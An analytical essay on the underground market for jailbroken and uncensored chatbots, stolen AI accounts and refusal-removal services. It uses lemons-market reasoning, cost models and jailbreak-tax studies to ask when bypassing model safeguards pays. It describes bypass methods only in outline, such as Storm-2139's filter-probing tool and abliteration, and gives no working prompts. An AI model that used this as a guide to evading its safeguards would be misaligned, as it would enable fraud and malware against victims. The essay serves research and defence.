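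Unrestricted chatbots can produce code that compiles but doesn't work. Lin and colleagues asked these services for programs that would exploit two known flaws in one piece of software. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked.

The chatbots' phishing was no better than what criminals already had. The researchers showed a mix of harmless and fraudulent messages to 83 American adults, who recognized 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of older ones that people had written without a language model. For phishing websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants also suspected more than a third of the harmless emails, so some of their success came from general wariness. They couldn't see sender addresses or links, which would normally help them.

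These results are from 2023, and any current model would write better code. The finding that the services depend on their suppliers is less dated. By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the models they ran on, and two when their websites closed. Yet 24 of the 25 listings were still up, so counting advertisements would not have revealed that most of the services had stopped working.

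### Resold Grok and a borrowed Mistral

The models behind these services have improved a lot since then, but the sellers' business has changed much less. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines Kriminal, a chatbot on the open web with a free version and four paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. Its seller advertised it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but ThreatDown, a security business owned by Malwarebytes, found a list of model suppliers in the code that the website sends to visitors' browsers. Most requests went to Grok, with a jailbreak added, and some went to models from Mistral and Meta. The site also offered Claude at 15 cents a message, though the code did not show where that access came from.

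Kriminal also rented its hosting, web search and payment processing from ordinary companies. Any of them could cut it off, but each sees only its own part of the business. The payment company, for instance, sees a cryptocurrency payment but not what the customer bought.

Kriminal's customers could have used Grok directly through xAI. They paid extra for a jailbreak that somebody else maintained and to avoid using their own accounts, which xAI could ban. At $12.99 for about 200 messages, the service isn't expensive.

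It may not have had much business, though. Kriminal's homepage claimed more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages sent. If both numbers are right, the average user had sent eight messages, when even the cheapest paid plan includes about 200 a month. At the pay-as-you-go price of ten cents, 18,400 messages come to $1,840. Subscriptions could have brought in more, but people who had sent eight messages were probably mostly trying the free version. (The site was new. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) dates ThreatDown's research to August 19, about three months after Kriminal obtained a security certificate for its web address.)

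Other sellers avoid depending on a closed model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, which the security company Sophos noticed on a hacking forum in August 2026. Its seller claims that it runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

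Luciferus costs $35, $55 or $75 a month on the forum and $22, $34.75 or $47.14 on its own website. Sophos doesn't explain the gap. The website is about 37% cheaper at every level, so the gap looks more like a deliberate discount, or a markup for forum readers, than a mistake. An average of advertised prices would therefore depend on which source was used.

Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of one such service, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). The service ran on an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral, with instructions to act like an AI without restrictions, and based its answers on public articles about computer security. It lacked the automatic target scanning and self-rewriting viruses that the seller had advertised.

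More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid, or roughly one in twenty. The study found similar services on sale for $60 to $700. If each of the 200 made one payment within that price range, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000. WormGPT's $28,325 would be near the low end of those totals.

Antipov (2026), in *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*, summarizes the security company Trellix's findings from underground forums in the first half of 2026. MessiahGPT gave new users 50 free requests, then charged from $8 a month. APEX AI, advertised as a planner for whole attacks, could run on the buyer's own machines, so no outside company could close the account. One version cost $100 a month. Trellix couldn't confirm where MessiahGPT's model came from or whether APEX AI could do everything advertised. It confirmed that a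 third service, DarkGPT, was working, but not whether it was a separate model or a wrapper around someone else's.

### The market for lemons

A buyer in this market sees an advertisement and a chat window. The seller knows which model is behind the window, how long the jailbreak has worked and whether the customer will get access at all. George Akerlof analyzed this kind of market in 1970 with the example of used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a lemon (a bad car) but the buyer doesn't.

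Suppose that unrestricted chatbots are worth between $0 and $100 a month to their sellers, with every value equally common, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could see each chatbot's quality, every chatbot would sell. For example, one worth $80 a month to its seller would sell for between $80 and $120 a month.

But buyers can't see the quality, so there can be only one price. At $60, the sellers whose chatbots are worth more than $60 stay away. Those that remain are worth $30 on average to their sellers and $45 to buyers, so nobody will pay $60. If the price falls to $45, the best of the remaining sellers leave too, and the average chatbot is now worth only $33.75 to a buyer. In general, at any price p, the average chatbot on offer is worth

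p/2 × 3/2 = 3p/4

to a buyer, which is less than p. No price works, and nobody trades, even though every seller has something that some buyer would gladly pay for.

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio applied this argument to public chat channels where thieves traded stolen card numbers and login details. Other researchers had added up the goods on offer and concluded that the channels were a sophisticated market worth a great deal of money. Herley and Florêncio thought this made little sense, because cards that could supposedly yield thousands of dollars were on sale for 50 cents.

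They explain the low prices partly by the number of "rippers", sellers who take payment and deliver nothing. Rippers work like a tax on every deal. If a genuine product is worth W to the buyer and a share x of sellers are rippers, the most a buyer can pay without expecting to lose is

(1 − x)·W

In one of their illustrations, a good card number yields $35 and sells for $3.50. If buyers insist on doubling their money, those numbers fit a market in which 80% of sellers are rippers. The 80% figure only illustrates how the tax works. They say nobody had observed enough completed sales to estimate the true share of rippers.

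The researchers' ten payments for chatbots give a very rough estimate that 30% of purchases never arrive. At that rate, a buyer would spend about $129 for each $90 subscription that arrived. Even then, the buyer couldn't be sure what they would get, because the nine working services differed so much.

The market has survived, although the simple version of Akerlof's model predicts that it would disappear. One reason is that buyers can test a chatbot by asking it something, which makes it easier to check than a stolen card. Another is that most sellers charge by the month, so a disappointed customer loses only one payment, and a seller who wants the next one has a reason to deliver. Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month and the seller spends $10 of it on the model. A seller who takes the money and delivers nothing makes $30 once, while an honest seller makes $20 a month and is ahead after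 two months. But if the service depends on a jailbreak that the seller expects to last only one month, cheating is more profitable. Subscriptions therefore encourage honesty most when the service runs on something durable, like an uncensored model.

### Trials, reviews and escrow

Sellers can show that a chatbot works by letting people try it. Kriminal has a free plan, and MessiahGPT offers 50 free requests. Lin and colleagues report that the seller of XXXGPT put a demonstration copy on Poe, an ordinary chatbot platform run by Quora. It stayed there for at least eight months, although Poe's rules forbid such uses.

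A trial shows that the chatbot answers now, but not that it will still answer next month, and the seller could run the trial on a better model than the one paying customers get. A beginner may also be unable to judge the result. XXXGPT, which offered a free demonstration, had the lowest share of working code of all nine services, but someone who can't program might notice only that it produced code. Trials can cost the seller sales as well as model fees, since a person who needs three phishing emails can get them free and leave.

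In this small sample, reviews were a better guide to quality than prices were. Buyers consistently praised Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT, and on average 49% of the code from these four compiled, compared with 27% for the other five services tested. All four also delivered what the buyer had paid for. But none of the listing pages had complaints of fraud, not even WormGPT's or FraudGPT's. Lin and colleagues found such complaints on separate discussion pages, which a buyer would have had to look for.

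A bad reputation also doesn't last if the seller can start again under a new name. Herley and Florêncio describe this in the card channels, where known rippers changed their nicknames. With chatbots, people can also take over a good name. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* describes criminal shops selling three versions of WormGPT after the original had closed, without explaining how the versions differed. These versions may have had no connection to the original. WormGPT's developer is very unlikely to sue over the use of the name, as a legitimate company could.

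With escrow, a third party, often the forum's administrator, holds the buyer's money until the buyer confirms delivery. This protects buyers from sellers who send nothing, like the three that cheated Lin and colleagues. It works less well for a chatbot that fails later, because by then the third party has usually released the money. Someone paying $8 for a month's access may also not want the delay or the fee. The buyer also has to trust the third party. On one of the card channels that Herley and Florêncio discuss, the administrator offered commands for checking whether a stolen card was valid. The commands didn't work as advertised and were probably meant to let the administrator steal the cards.

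People can avoid being cheated by dealing repeatedly with someone who has delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore expect crime to divide into two tiers. Organized groups trade among themselves and avoid the ripper tax (the losses to dishonest traders), while newcomers and people without contacts buy in the open market and get cheated.

### Why sell a method that works?

Why would someone sell a money-making secret for $35 a month instead of using it? Herley and Florêncio argue that people sell stolen cards because the cards are easy to get and hard to turn into money. Some sellers are newcomers, some are looking for long-term partners, and some tried the crime, found it wasn't profitable and now sell equipment to people who still expect it to be. Herley and Florêncio compare this to the Klondike gold rush of 1897. More than 100,000 people set out and fewer than 4,000 found gold,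 while merchants in Seattle sold the prospectors over $25 million worth of goods.

The puzzle is smaller for chatbots than for cards. Two people can't both empty the same bank account, but a seller can rent out a jailbreak and keep using it. The real cost of selling is that more use gives the AI company more chances to notice. Take a jailbreak that earns its owner m dollars a day and lasts T days if kept private. With N customers who each bring in a daily profit of g, and a shorter life of T′ days, selling is better when

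(m + N·g)·T′ > m·T

The fraudster from the earlier example makes $50 a day from a jailbreak that would last 100 days if kept private and 20 if others used it. Keeping it private would earn $5,000. If the fraudster kept using it but also sold access to 50 customers, at a profit of 60 cents a day on each, the total would be (50 + 30) × 20 = $1,600. The fraudster would need at least 334 customers to earn more by selling, which is more than the leaked Mistral service had. But a programmer who can make only $1 a day from using the jailbreak would earn $100 by keeping it private and $620 by selling access to the same 50 customers.

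People who sell jailbreaks are mostly those who can't earn much by using them. The jailbreaks may still be good, because fraud also requires victims, bank accounts and someone to collect the money, and a good programmer may have none of these. But a buyer who hopes to get rich from a jailbreak has reason to wonder why its seller expected to earn more from subscriptions.

Customers don't shorten the life of an uncensored model, so T′ equals T and every profitable customer is a gain. A seller has no reason to keep the model secret, but also can't charge customers for access to a secret. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) shows how this limits prices. Of the 16,106 listings it collected from three underground forums, 32 involved uncensored models. About five in eight of those promoted an application. In the rest, users gave away instructions for setting up a similar chatbot at home as an alternative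 to the paid services.

A seller who calls himself Trim went from giving jailbreak methods away to selling them. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports research by Cato Networks, a security company that followed Trim's posts on a Russian-language forum. On March 31, 2026, Trim posted a free tutorial on jailbreaking Claude, and another user confirmed in a detailed reply that the methods worked. On June 21, Trim came back with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that scans websites for weaknesses and writes a report. It combined a jailbroken Claude with GLM-5, a Chinese model, and 14 conventional scanning programs. He built it with an API key that he said he bought from a reseller for $4.

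The free tutorial may have been good marketing. It showed buyers that Trim knew what he was doing, which an advertisement can't, and he gave up little income by sharing his methods if he wasn't earning much from them. In June he was mostly selling convenience, because forum readers already had the tutorial and could get many scanning programs elsewhere. He offered free keys to the first 50 testers, but it is unclear whether anyone ever paid.

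### Who says the market is booming?

Much of what we know about these services comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. They have the staff to watch criminal forums, but they benefit when customers are worried. ThreatDown's page on Kriminal advertises its longer report, which warns readers that they have "six months to prepare". The page's central claim is still fairly strong, because it rests on code that anyone could have downloaded. The claim also makes Kriminal look less impressive, which would not make customers more worried.

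The evidence on Luciferus is thinner. Sophos sent it one malware request and got back some code, which its researchers neither ran nor checked. Sophos concludes from this and similar cases that AI is lowering barriers for less skilled criminals. That may be true, but the Luciferus test shows only that the chatbot didn't refuse the request.

Sellers and security companies can end up exaggerating the same product. Xanthorox, an AI platform for criminals, first appeared in a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and on forums in February 2025, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* calls one of its demonstration videos an advertising stunt and says that alarmed descriptions on security blogs added to its mystique. Such posts give the seller free publicity from a source that buyers are likely to believe.

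Counting mentions has the same weakness as counting listings. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* cites a rise of more than 200% in mentions and use of malicious AI tools on criminal forums between 2024 and 2025. A mention could be a sale, a complaint, a joke or a link to a news story. Herley and Florêncio warn that activity where tools are sold doesn't show how much money there is to be made with them.

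Independent researchers have found much less enthusiasm. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied forum posts kept by the University of Cambridge. Their main sample has 97,895 threads that mention AI and started between November 2022 and December 2025, and they read more than 3,000 of them closely. They later added threads up to July 2026. WormGPT came up in small bursts, never in more than 25 threads at a time. Many of the posts about such tools were requests for free access, which fits the leaked service, where 19 out of 20 registered users never paid.

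Hughes and colleagues conclude that jailbroken chatbots matter less for learning to hack than people have claimed. Beginners on hacking forums have ready-made scripts, and they value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. Most of the AI use the researchers found involved ordinary commercial products. They add that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend.

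Some security companies now make similar claims. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market past its early hype, in which criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* finds that most of the advanced tools on offer repackage open-source programs, and that an attack will probably fail if the buyer doesn't understand the output. These claims are more convincing than the alarming ones because they do less to sell security products.

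Forum data miss whatever criminals do in private. If Herley and Florêncio are right about the two tiers, the best services would rarely appear on an open forum, and Hughes and colleagues deliberately left organized crime groups and governments out of their study. But records from hackers' own computers also point to mainstream models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's security researchers of prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The histories included records from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which the hackers had used to write malware and look for vulnerabilities. Hackers this careless may not be typical, but their records show actual use rather than advertising.

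## How do stolen accounts and open-weight models affect demand for jailbreaks?

Hackers need an account to use Claude or Gemini, and many use one that somebody else pays for. Stolen accounts make jailbreaking cheaper, which increases demand for jailbreaks, so in economic terms they are a complement. Uncensored open-weight models are a substitute and reduce demand, because people who can get the same help from one don't need a jailbreak.

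### What stolen access costs

In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that LLMjacking, the theft of AI accounts and computing power, had clearly increased that year. According to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would cut to $6.

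Most discounts are probably smaller. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) found some discounts of 70% to 90%. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security. Techzine mentions an earlier campaign that resold access at 40% to 60% below retail. Trim, the forum seller who built a scanning tool on a jailbroken Claude, said he paid $4 for his API key, but a key's price doesn't show the size of the discount unless we know how much the buyer could use the key before its owner canceled it.

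Stolen access is cheap partly because thieves collect it along with other data on a victim's computer. Kirk examined a Telegram release of data from 5,871 infected machines and found thousands of working login tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group that steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

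The average price of a stolen account doubled in 2026, according to Techzine. More theft alone would have pushed prices down, so demand has probably grown faster than supply. Prices may also have risen because thieves now sell accounts with more expensive plans.

The victims' losses can be much larger than the sellers' income. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers break-ins that Google's investigators worked on. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. In one case, a service shifted almost $1 million in model costs to a single company while selling unlimited access for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) names a service with that price, Jet Night, which Google believes runs on stolen keys. At $60 a month, a seller would need about 16,000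 monthly payments to match the victim's loss. But the seller doesn't pay for the model, so almost any price is profitable.

Some cheap access comes from promotional credits instead of a customer's account. Poison Claude, a service that Kirk investigated, collected the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud business offers and used them to resell Claude. A configuration error revealed that the service had nearly 900 active users.

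Many of these customers may never have tried a jailbreak. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use such services to reach American models they can't use directly, and other customers may just want to pay less. The size of this market is therefore a poor guide to the number of jailbreakers.

### Who bears the cost of a ban

A model still refuses the same requests when someone uses it through a stolen account. But in the rule for when a jailbreak is worthwhile, a stolen account lowers c, the cost of each use, and can lower r, the expected penalty, because if the AI company detects the jailbreak, it closes someone else's account.

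The thief or buyer still loses access if the AI company bans the account. Hultquist told the Financial Times that some sellers offer "guaranteed access", which means they provide new login details at no extra charge after a ban.

This matters most during the search for a jailbreak, when failed attempts attract attention. In the earlier example, a search of 1,750 requests cost $35 in fees and about $170 in replacement accounts. With a 90% discount and free replacements, the total falls to $3.50. Sugue reports a case in which thieves made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or at least 17 a second. At that rate, the search would take under two minutes. That is too fast for the victim to notice from a bill, though the AI company's monitoring might detect it.

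A guarantee like this attracts the customers who cost the most, as insurance often does. Suppose a replacement account costs the seller $5. A programmer who gets banned once in ten months costs 50 cents a month in replacements, while a jailbreaker who gets banned 20 times a month costs $100. A seller who charges each $60 a month loses money on the jailbreaker. Sellers therefore have good reason to limit replacements or drop such customers, whatever they promise in advertisements.

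Cheap stolen accounts probably increase demand for jailbreaks mainly among people who are already committing crimes. Someone who jailbreaks a model on their own account may break only the company's terms of use, whereas using a stolen key is a crime in most countries. A novelist who used one to get a violent scene would take on a much larger risk to save a few dollars. The extra offense matters less to people who are already breaking the law, and Kirk points out that stolen access makes their other activity harder to trace. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims.

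Buyers also have to trust the reseller. Many resellers pass requests through their own servers, where they can read all of them and substitute a cheaper model. A customer paying for a jailbroken Claude may not be able to tell whether a bad answer came from the jailbreak or from a different model.

### Storm-2139

In a lawsuit, Microsoft accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of selling stolen access to AI services together with a way around the safeguards. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), its members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts for services including the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Information Security Buzz describes three tiers: creators who developed the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who made the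 forbidden content, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services* reports that, besides the stolen credentials, the defendants had a software tool for learning which phrases Microsoft and OpenAI flagged. The credentials alone would not have got the group past Microsoft's filters. Its customers needed both the account and the bypass, so it made sense to sell them together.

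According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*, Microsoft filed its complaint under seal in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court unsealed it in mid-January. Microsoft did not yet know who the ten defendants were, but it obtained a temporary restraining order. In February 2025 it amended the complaint to name four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them, according to Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits*.

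These are allegations in a civil case, and Microsoft would find it hard to collect damages from someone in Iran. The defendants may worry more about being named publicly. A seller who counted on staying anonymous would have expected almost no penalty, but other sellers can now see that Microsoft identified several members of a group spread across at least four countries.

### Models that never refuse

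In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap seems to be larger in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Epoch published that estimate a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed since.

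According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to make it less useful to hackers. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

This kind of safeguard has a clear advantage for an open-weight model because users can remove the model's refusals, but that doesn't give it knowledge it never had. They would have to train it on the missing material, which takes more data and skill. Still, a model that scores 81% can already do most of what the test measures.

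Van hamme argues in *Jailbreaking* that attackers are more likely to use altered open-weight models than to keep looking for jailbreaks. An attacker only has to alter a model once, but has to adapt a jailbreak each time the company improves its defenses. In the rule, this means people who use an altered model can spread the search cost F over as many uses as they like.

The argument is sound, but many criminals still use closed models. The criminal chatbot Kriminal ran mostly on Grok, and the prompt histories that Cisco found came largely from ordinary commercial tools. One likely reason is that the largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. If a model needs eight data-center chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each, running it costs $20 an hour even when nobody is using it. Someone also has to know how to set it up.

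Instead of renting chips themselves, people can now pay companies for access to open-weight models with the refusals removed. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes Abliteration.ai, a startup that removes the refusals from such models and hosts them, including a version of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Plans start at $20 a month, the price of one hour on the rented chips in the example. The company can charge so little because many customers share the same hardware.

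Removing refusals doesn't take long either. In a May 2026 test, the Financial Times and the safety group Alice used tools for this purpose to remove the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. Mills partly presents this as a test of Abliteration.ai, but Abliteration.ai launched four months later. Mills adds that Abliteration.ai's own models have produced password-stealing code and instructions for growing dangerous pathogens, but doesn't say who ran those tests or whether the output was correct.

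Customers of such a service have less privacy than if they ran a model themselves, because they have to trust the company with their requests. The company could also close their accounts.

Stolen computing power solves the same problem for people willing to break into other people's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects an alleged China-linked espionage group of running open-weight models on hacked cloud servers. The victim pays for the hardware, and no AI company can monitor the requests. In April another attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense.

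Theft can raise or lower demand for jailbreaks. A stolen API key makes jailbreaks more useful by making a closed model cheaper to use, whereas a stolen server reduces the need for them by making an open-weight model cheaper to run. We don't know which effect is larger, but stolen keys probably matter more for most criminals, because using a key takes less skill than running a model on someone else's server.

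### How much a jailbreak damages the answers

A jailbroken model may answer a question incorrectly. This is hard to measure with real harmful requests, because only an expert can judge a bomb design, and researchers usually have no unrestricted version of the model for comparison.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (*The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025) avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then used eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. To test Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, so that Claude's existing safeguards made it refuse them. As a check, they also reworded the problems to be about things like unicorns, and kept only those that Claude could still solve in that form.

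They define the jailbreak tax as

(A − J)/A

where A is the model's accuracy without the safeguards and J is its accuracy when jailbroken. J covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a mistake.

The tax depended heavily on the jailbreak. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. One jailbreak had a tax of 91%, which cut that to about 8%. Others barely reduced accuracy. On Claude, the tax reached 26%. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters did no better than the smaller ones.

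Retraining the Llama models to stop refusing reduced their accuracy very little. This is one of the ways people make uncensored models, so the loss of accuracy seems to affect people who jailbreak a model much more than those who alter one.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty or from professional testers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

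Jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by an average of 33.1%. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the jailbroken scores averaged over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
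| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 |
| Hazardous biology | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 | 71.9 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| DNA cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 | 75.8 |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss comes from the cloning questions, which require several steps of planning. Without them, its average loss would be about 3.5%.

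The studies disagree about whether better models have a lower jailbreak tax, perhaps because they used different jailbreaks. Two-thirds of the jailbreaks in the newer study disguise the request with some kind of code, which stronger models can read more easily. The most damaging jailbreaks in the older study used another model to rewrite the text around the question. If the rewriting adds confusing or misleading material, a larger model may not do much better. The older study also did not choose the best of ten ways to ask, so it may overstate how much a careful attacker would lose.

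Zhu and colleagues warn developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model less dangerous, a conclusion that doesn't favor their employer, Anthropic. Tests of GPT-5.6 are consistent with this warning, since OpenAI's best jailbreak barely lowered the model's score on cyber tasks in the company's own testing.

The averages don't account for whether a jailbreak gets past the filters, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't. The main exception was the automated method that AISI announced in February 2026. It evaded Anthropic's filter on 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Some of the complicated codes also got through at least half the time, but they lowered the models' accuracy by about a third. Attackers who can't run the best method therefore get worse answers as well as more refusals.

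Jailbreaks reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced the score by an average of 40%, to about 35%, although one reduced it by less than 2%. The researchers adapted the jailbreaks to this setting themselves, and they think a more skilled attacker might lose less performance.

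### When a jailbroken model is still the better choice

When jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored within five percentage points of the older Opus 4.5 on every set of questions in the table. Anthropic released the two models about ten weeks apart, so by this rough measure an average jailbreak sets an attacker back by about ten weeks of progress, compared with about three months for using the best open-weight model. The comparison favors the jailbreak, because Opus 4.6 was thinking for as long as possible and Opus 4.5 was not. For someone with an average jailbreak, then, a closed model has only a small advantage over an open-weight one.

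We can put this in terms of the earlier rule, in which V is the value of a usable answer, n the number of uses, and q the chance of getting one. For a jailbroken model, q is roughly s·A·(1 − t), where s is the attack success rate, A the model's accuracy without safeguards and t the jailbreak tax. A jailbroken closed model is the better choice when

V·[s·A·(1 − t) − O] > F/n + c + r − h

where O is the open-weight model's accuracy and h the cost of using it for one task. The left side is what the attacker gains from better answers, and the right side is the extra cost of getting them.

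The numbers in the table are invented, except the tax rates of 40% and 2%, which are close to those in the newer study. The value of s is assumed to be 90%.

| Task | Closed model, no safeguards | Jailbreak tax | Closed model, jailbroken | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 99% | 0% | 89% | 98% |
| Hard science question | 90% | 5% | 77% | 85% |
| Long hacking task, average jailbreak | 60% | 40% | 32% | 40% |
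| Long hacking task, best jailbreak | 60% | 2% | 53% | 40% |

The jailbroken model does better than the open-weight model only on the last line. If the attacker can retry blocked requests until they succeed, the two are roughly tied on the science question, but the open-weight model still does better on the long task when the jailbreak is average.

If completing the hacking task is worth $1,000, the best jailbreak adds about $129 to the expected value of each attempt. FAR.AI's lower bound on the search cost for Claude Fable 5 was about $14,200, so an attacker would need at least 110 attempts to recover it, before counting fees and bans. If open-weight models catch up in about 200 days, the attacker would have to make an attempt roughly every other day to recover the cost by then, and the jailbreak would have to keep working that long. An attacker who isn't in a hurry could save the money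 and wait for the open-weight model.

A jailbreak can also be worthwhile for easy tasks if it costs nothing. Suppose a scammer already has a ChatGPT account, finds a working jailbreak online and wants ten phishing emails a month, each worth $10. The open-weight model would be slightly more reliable, which is worth about 90 cents an email. But a $20 subscription to a hosted version would cost $2 an email, so the scammer does better with the jailbreak unless a ban would be costly. This may be why people still jailbreak popular chatbots for things that an open-weight model does well.

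For some people, an open-weight model is no substitute. A hobbyist who wants to beat Anthropic's filters won't be satisfied by a model that has none. An AI lab that wants to train its own model on Claude's reasoning has to get that reasoning from Claude.

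## What do exploit kits show about attacks sold as a service?

An exploit kit was a packaged tool that broke into people's computers when they visited a web page. Criminals could rent one without understanding the attacks inside it, much as they can now rent a jailbroken chatbot. The first kits appeared around 2006 and soon became one of the main ways of spreading malware, but by 2020 most had disappeared. Because the trade has largely ended, its history gives some idea of how a market for jailbreaks might develop.

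### Authors, traffic sellers and installers

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes how an exploit kit attacked a visitor's computer. The visitor opened a web page, usually on an ordinary site that criminals had hacked, and the page sent the browser through several other addresses to a server running the kit. The kit checked the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins (add-ons such as Adobe Flash) and picked a matching exploit. If the exploit worked, the computer downloaded and ran the malware the kit's customer had chosen. Blackhole, the most popular kit, succeeded on about 9% to 14% of visitors, judging by screenshots of its control panel.

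Kit authors wrote the software and sold or rented it. Their customers supplied the malware and had to find visitors, which they could do by buying traffic. One traffic service, SellMeYourTraffic, paid website owners between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visits, accepted visits of any quality, and sent the visitors to servers running the Blackhole kit.

Criminals who didn't want to run a kit could pay for infected computers instead. In this trade, called pay-per-install, a client supplied malware and a service installed it on as many computers as the client paid for. Many services bought the infections from affiliates, who might use an exploit kit, pirated software or computers they already controlled.

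For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that posed as newly infected computers and collected the clients' files, but didn't run the files on anyone's computer or try to claim payment for installing them. They gathered more than a million files from connections in 15 countries. One month of these files included at least 12 of the 20 most common malware families on a security company's list.

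A thousand infected computers in the United States or Britain cost $100 to $180, while a thousand in the least popular regions, mostly in Asia, cost $7 or $8. Suppose a kit operator buys visits at $3 per thousand and infects 10% of the visitors. A thousand infections then take 10,000 visits and cost $30. If they sell for $100, the operator makes $70 per thousand and covers a kit rental of $500 a month after about 7,100 infections. (The margin was probably smaller in practice, since the services took a cut and the cheapest visits may have come from the cheapest countries.)

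The services also put several clients' malware on the same computer, so they could afford to pay an affiliate more than any one client paid them. Caballero and colleagues found affiliates who seemed to take advantage of this by buying infections from the same service they sold to. But every additional program made the computer's owner more likely to notice and remove them all. Similarly, every additional customer who rents a jailbreak makes the model's developer more likely to notice and block it.

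### What Blackhole cost

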